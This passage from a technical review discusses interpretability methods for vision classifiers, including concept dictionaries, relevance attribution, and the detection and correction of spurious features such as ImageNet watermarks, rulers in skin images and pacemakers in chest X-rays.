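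The second part of the framework, which links concepts across layers, does use the output. Kim and colleagues sample one feature vector per image, with probability proportional to the vector's contribution to the output. This keeps sky and grass from dominating the 50,000 vectors per layer. They then group the vectors with bisecting k-means, which splits clusters in two until there are enough, and use the cluster centres as concepts. For a given class, they show the concepts with the highest attribution to the class score. Relevance therefore affects which vectors are clustered and which concepts are shown, but k-means groups the vectors by distance.

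They chose k-means over sparse autoencoders because it reconstructed a ResNet-50's activations better in most layers, but the comparison is weak. In six of the eight layers they list, the autoencoder's error was 1.25 to 1.90 times the length of the original vector. Outputting all zeros would give an error of 1, so the training must have failed in those layers. In the last two, the autoencoder did slightly better than k-means (errors of 0.51 and 0.48 against 0.61 and 0.51).

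To choose an attribution method for the links, Kim and colleagues deleted lower-layer concepts in order of importance and measured how far the activations moved away from a higher-layer concept. Over 100 ImageNet images, the activations moved away fastest when Integrated Gradients set the order. This supports the links between concepts, but they again did not measure the class score.

### How readable are the entries?

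In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction leads to understandable concepts. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of three vision transformers, using three image collections, for a total of 27 combinations.

Their main measure adapts a test from language models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model uses these descriptions, paired with an entry's activations, to guess what the entry responds to. The language model then uses only that guess to predict the entry's activations in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect.

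The autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average readability scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. A second measure, of whether the images that activate an entry look alike, never exceeded 0.11. The two measures didn't correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction quality or sparsity. Tuning an autoencoder on those standard metrics may therefore not make it more readable.

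The set-up may explain some of the low scores. The captions describe a coarse 4 × 4 grid and can lose the detail an entry responds to. In a study with 16 people, human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The simplest autoencoders were also not very sparse, with about half of their entries active at once. The highest score, 0.43, came from a type with less than 1% of its entries active.

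Chiaburu and colleagues selected the example images by activation and didn't test whether the entries affect a prediction, so their results don't contradict the finding that relevant entries are easier to interpret. Both results would follow if a dictionary contained many entries that are hard to interpret and don't affect the output.

### Linking parts to the whole image

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one autoencoder on patch tokens and another on the embedding of the whole image, both from CLIP. A sparse matrix $C$ without negative entries connects them:

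$$z_G \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(C \bar{z}_L + b)$$

Here $z_G$ holds the activations of the image-level entries, $\bar{z}_L$ holds those of the patch-level entries combined over all positions, and $b$ is a constant. If the row of $C$ for "bird" has large values for "wing" and "tail", those parts predict the bird entry. Training first learns the two dictionaries separately, then learns $C$, and finally alternates between adjusting $C$ and adjusting the patch-level dictionary.

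For 11 broad categories with annotated parts, the links matched the correct pairs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links based on how often two entries occur together. The final alternating stage accounts for much of this advantage, mainly by finding links that the earlier stages miss.

Both dictionaries are learned by reconstruction, so the method chooses concepts by activation. A new linear classifier, trained on the image-level entries, then predicts the class. An entry's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight, which is exact because the classifier is linear. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 78.4%, about two points below the 80.2% of a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's embeddings. As with FaCT, the explanation describes a newly built classifier.

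Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested how single concepts affect the output. They set one patch-level entry to zero inside the annotated outline of a part and recorded the probability of the predicted class. For "snake body", the average fall was 16.7%, and the largest was over 30%. Setting random entries to zero changed almost nothing, and setting the same entry to zero outside the outline had much less effect than inside it.

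This shows that the chosen entries matter to the new classifier, but the change reaches the prediction through the learned matrix $C$, not through CLIP's own attention layers. CLIP might combine the same patches differently, or already have copied their content into the class token, as in Akash and colleagues' experiment. Changing the patch tokens at an early layer and running the original network from there would directly test how CLIP itself uses the patches.

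## Can relevance-based concepts expose and correct reliance on spurious features?

If a prediction depends on a concept, removing the concept should change the classifier's mistakes. Spurious features provide a practical test. These are patterns, such as watermarks, that appear with a class in the data but have nothing to do with it. They do harm only if the classifier uses them, and relevance is meant to measure that use.

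Ordinary test accuracy often doesn't reveal reliance on spurious features, because the test images tend to have the same spurious features as the training images. In one design from the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 98% of the images in one class have the spurious feature and 98% of those in the other class lack it. A classifier that uses only this feature gets 98% of such images right, but its average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the feature) is 50%, the same as guessing. The validation set has 200 images, so each of the two rare groups has only two, too few to show whether a correction worked.

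### The watermark on the cartons

The watermark of Chinese characters that PCX found in ImageNet's "carton" class usually sits near the centre of the photograph. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used SpRAy to show that the TorchVision version of VGG16 uses this watermark as evidence for "carton". Chormai and colleagues examined the same case with DRSA, searching for four subspaces at the end of the network's fourth block and looking at heatmaps of a few carton images. Only the fourth subspace, S4, clearly highlighted the characters when they were prominent.

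The same photographs often have a timestamp or domain name in the bottom right corner. The network probably doesn't use it, because standard preprocessing crops it off.

To test how well S4 identifies affected images, Chormai and colleagues labelled 100 other carton images by hand and found the watermark in 42 of them. They scored each image by its positive relevance through S4. The AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.909. For SpRAy, they grouped heatmaps into four clusters and scored images by their distance to a cluster's centre. The best cluster gave an AUROC of 0.842.

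With only 100 images, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The example images for two of SpRAy's four clusters all had the watermark, and a score based on both might have done better than either alone. But SpRAy works best when a feature stays in one place, as this watermark mostly does. Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when the position varies.

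The experiment also has no activation-based baseline. DSA, the version of DRSA that searches without relevance, might have isolated the watermark equally well.

### Subtracting the watermark's relevance

The simplest correction would subtract all of S4's relevance from the carton score. But S4 also carries other contributions, especially negative ones, so Chormai and colleagues subtract only the excess over its average:

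$$f^{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\left(0,\; R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the carton score, $R_4(x)$ is the relevance of S4 for image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[R_4]$ is the average of that relevance over training images of cartons.

Suppose the average is 2, and a watermarked crate scores 14 for "carton" and 12 for "crate". If S4 has a relevance of 7, the correction subtracts 5 from the "carton" score, and "crate" wins 12 to 9. A clean carton with an S4 relevance of 1 keeps its full score. Many of the training cartons have watermarks, so the average includes some watermark evidence, which the correction leaves in place.

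The test used cartons and the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Chormai and colleagues pasted a half-transparent watermark onto 25% of the non-carton images, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting S4's excess relevance regained 3.6 points, and retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks regained 4.8. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so these gains are 9 and 12 of the 250 images, a difference of only three images between the two remedies.

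Only non-carton images received watermarks, so anything that lowers the carton score could have helped. But the choice of S4 seems to have mattered, because subtracting any of the other subspaces helped less, and the S4 correction did about as well as the original network on unaltered images. The S4 correction's advantage over the original network grew when 50% of the non-carton images had watermarks.

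For retraining, Chormai and colleagues had to extract watermarks, paste them onto training images and choose how many images to alter. Retraining worked better the more images they altered, and the retrained network runs at its normal speed. The DRSA correction needs no altered images and leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it requires a backward pass for every new image. Chormai and colleagues call it purely unsupervised, although someone still has to recognise that S4 represents the watermark. It is most useful when the spurious feature is too mixed up with the object to paste in or cut out easily.

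The correction also relies on LRP's estimate of S4's share of the score and doesn't run the network with S4 removed. A concept's share can differ from the effect of removing it.

### Following a watermark from channel to class

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP, which traces relevance through single channels, to find a similar watermark feature in a VGG16 with batch normalisation. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the watermark was. They ranked the channels by their relevance within that band. The images that most activated the top channels showed white strokes, while the images where those channels were most relevant showed, more specifically, white strokes in written characters.

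To test whether the prediction depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network still recognised the safe without them. This result is for a single photograph, and in another of the paper's examples the network depends strongly on such an artefact.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from one of these channels, number 361, and looking for the classes where it was most relevant. Images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks that the network used. Some of the watermarks are so faint that a person checking the images could easily miss them.

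This finding complicates the carton experiment, which treats "safe" as one of the classes that a watermark should count as evidence against. If the TorchVision VGG16 also uses watermarks as evidence for safes, correcting only the carton score will not fix that.

The network also uses channel 361 legitimately, to detect puma whiskers and the threads of spider webs. Deleting the channel would remove valid evidence for those classes, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes where it responds to a spurious feature.

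### Rulers, plasters and pacemakers

Medical images often contain traces of how they were taken. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for such artefacts in classifiers for skin lesions, images of the digestive tract and chest X-rays. For each class, they used the relevance of a hidden layer's channels to group images whose predictions have similar reasons, and to group channels that the network uses in similar ways.

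In a ResNet-50 trained on about 20,000 skin images, the clusters showed that the network used rulers as evidence for melanoma and plasters as evidence for harmless moles. In a VGG16 trained on chest X-rays, they showed that the network used pacemakers as evidence for an enlarged heart. The ruler images formed a group only when Pahde and colleagues clustered hidden-layer relevance. When they clustered pixel heatmaps, as SpRAy originally did, the ruler images were scattered because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture.

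A method that compares channels by their activations also found the ruler, so relevance wasn't essential for detecting it. Artefacts also don't always stand out. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of one class's heart recordings. The affected predictions formed a cluster, but not an outlier, because they were as typical as the rest. PCX, which describes typical predictions, identified them as one of the class's main strategies.

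Other recent work exposes artefacts without attribution. *S²COPE* (2026) generates named concepts. For skin images, these included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which describe coloured patches that often appear next to benign lesions. Inserting a patch made the classifier miss 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had recognised. When it was retrained with patch images filtered out, it still missed 59.9%. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) changes named concepts inside medical classifiers and uses the resulting prediction flips to distinguish causal concepts from spurious ones. This tests a concept's effect on the output directly, while relevance only estimates it.

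### Four ways to correct a medical classifier

Relevance clusters can provide the first examples of an artefact, but for the correction Pahde and colleagues use a direction in a hidden layer instead of the clusters. To find it, they train a linear classifier, as TCAV does, to separate activations with and without the artefact. They rank the remaining images by the classifier's output, a person checks the top images and corrects the labels, and the process repeats. In a ResNet-50, such directions were usually better than the best single channel at picking out images with rulers (in one layer, average precision was 0.92 against 0.70).

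They then compared four corrections:

- **RRR** continues training with a penalty when the prediction is sensitive to pixels inside the artefact.
- **RR-ClArC** continues training with a penalty when the prediction is sensitive to the artefact's direction.
- **P-ClArC** removes the artefact's direction from the activations without any training.
- **Reactive P-ClArC** does the same, but only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact seems to be present.

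For a controlled test, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images before training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary test images and on test images that all have the circle:

| Correction | VGG16, ordinary | VGG16, circle | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, circle | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
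| None | 85 | 25 | 87 | 28 | 81 | 27 |
| RRR | 82 | 73 | 84 | 51 | 77 | 59 |
| RR-ClArC | 82 | 64 | 86 | 76 | 81 | 31 |
| P-ClArC | 42 | 58 | 82 | 59 | 81 | 30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 84 | 59 | 87 | 60 | 81 | 30 |

Without a correction, the circle makes most predictions wrong. Further training recovers much of the lost accuracy in both convolutional networks, but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by one to three points. In the vision transformer, the three methods that use a concept direction barely help. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to the direction to zero, yet accuracy on images with the circle rose by only four points. The direction evidently didn't capture everything the network had learned about the circle. Low sensitivity to a concept vector is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has stopped using an artefact.

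RRR needs a mask of the artefact in each affected image, and relevance can provide one. When Pahde and colleagues replaced the exact masks with LRP heatmaps for the artefact's direction, accuracy with the circle was 70% in VGG16, close to the 73% with exact masks. In ResNet-50, it was 44%, compared with 51%.

All of these correction results are for artefacts that Pahde and colleagues inserted themselves. They also found real artefacts (rulers and pacemakers), but didn't report how well the corrections work on those.

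### When the artefact shares a direction with real evidence

P-ClArC's drop from 85% to 42% on ordinary images shows the main difficulty with removing concepts. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, trace such damage to an assumption behind the method, which replaces an activation vector $a$ with

$$a - v\,v^\top (a - \bar{z})$$

where $v$ is the artefact's direction, with length 1, and $\bar{z}$ is the average activation vector of clean images. The correction sets every image's coordinate along $v$ to the clean average. This is harmless only if clean images don't vary along $v$, which requires all other concepts to be at right angles to it.

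Suppose the first of two channels responds to pale skin and the second to glare. The direction $v$ for "reflection" is (0.8, 0.6), because a bright reflection activates both, and the average clean image has activations (1, 1). A clean image of pale skin has activations (6, 1). It differs from the average by (5, 0), so its excess along $v$ is 4, and the correction subtracts 4 × (0.8, 0.6). The result is (2.8, −1.4). The image had no reflection, but it has lost more than half of its pale-skin activation. Its glare activation is also negative, which can't occur after a ReLU.

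Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on skin images. Clean images varied considerably along the reflection direction, and those with pale skin or white patches had high values. The estimated direction was also inexact. When they added reflections to images, the resulting change in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their best estimate and 0.33 to 0.34 with the weights of a linear classifier. As with Doumanoglou and colleagues' decoding and encoding directions, the weights that detect an artefact are a poor estimate of how it changes the activations.

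Their solution is to remove the direction only when necessary. One condition is that the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, and another is that a detector finds the artefact in the image. They removed directions for plasters, skin markers and reflections in three networks, with these accuracies in per cent on clean images and on images with an added reflection:

| Removal | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet, clean | EfficientNet, reflection |
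| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| For affected classes | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| If the artefact is detected | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

Always removing the directions lowers accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. Requiring both conditions avoids nearly all of this loss, but it also loses most of the benefit in VGG16, where accuracy on images with a reflection rises by 7 points instead of 37. If a condition misses an affected image, the mistake is not corrected. The class condition is the best compromise here, but the correction can still remove valid evidence from the images it changes.

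The carton correction has similar conditions, since it changes only one class's score and only when S4's relevance is above average. But S4 has 128 dimensions, a quarter of the layer, so it could easily capture evidence besides the watermark. The small test on five classes couldn't reveal much damage of this kind.

### Spurious features that have no place in the image

Some spurious features, unlike watermarks and rulers, don't occupy particular pixels. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, used 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier should distinguish early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A classifier that used only size would get 82% of the images right, and its heatmap might highlight the follicle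 just as a correct classifier's would. Bender and colleagues, including three of the DRSA paper's four authors, warn that attribution can miss sensitivity to size, position or colour, as well as reliance on something being absent.

One method generates altered images that change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, which can be a person, decides whether each change affected the real feature. If it didn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. For example, if enlarging a small early follicle changes the classifier's prediction to "growing", the altered image becomes a training example of a large early follicle.

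They compared this with retraining the last layer and with the two ClArC methods on the follicles and on a set of tissue images where the hospital's staining and scanner correlated with cancer. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent:

| Method | Tissue images | Follicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.9 | 73.3 |
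| P-ClArC | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Generated images | 78.7 | 83.9 |

RR-ClArC clearly beats last-layer retraining on both datasets, so correcting a concept direction can work well. But every method in the table that needed labels for the spurious feature received perfect labels. In practice, someone has to find the feature first, and the *Reproducibility study* reports that SpRAy struggles to supply these labels when features are complex or the rare groups are very small.

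Generating images avoids the need for those labels but relies on the teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A hospital with only biased data wouldn't have such a network. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on synthetic images of coloured squares.
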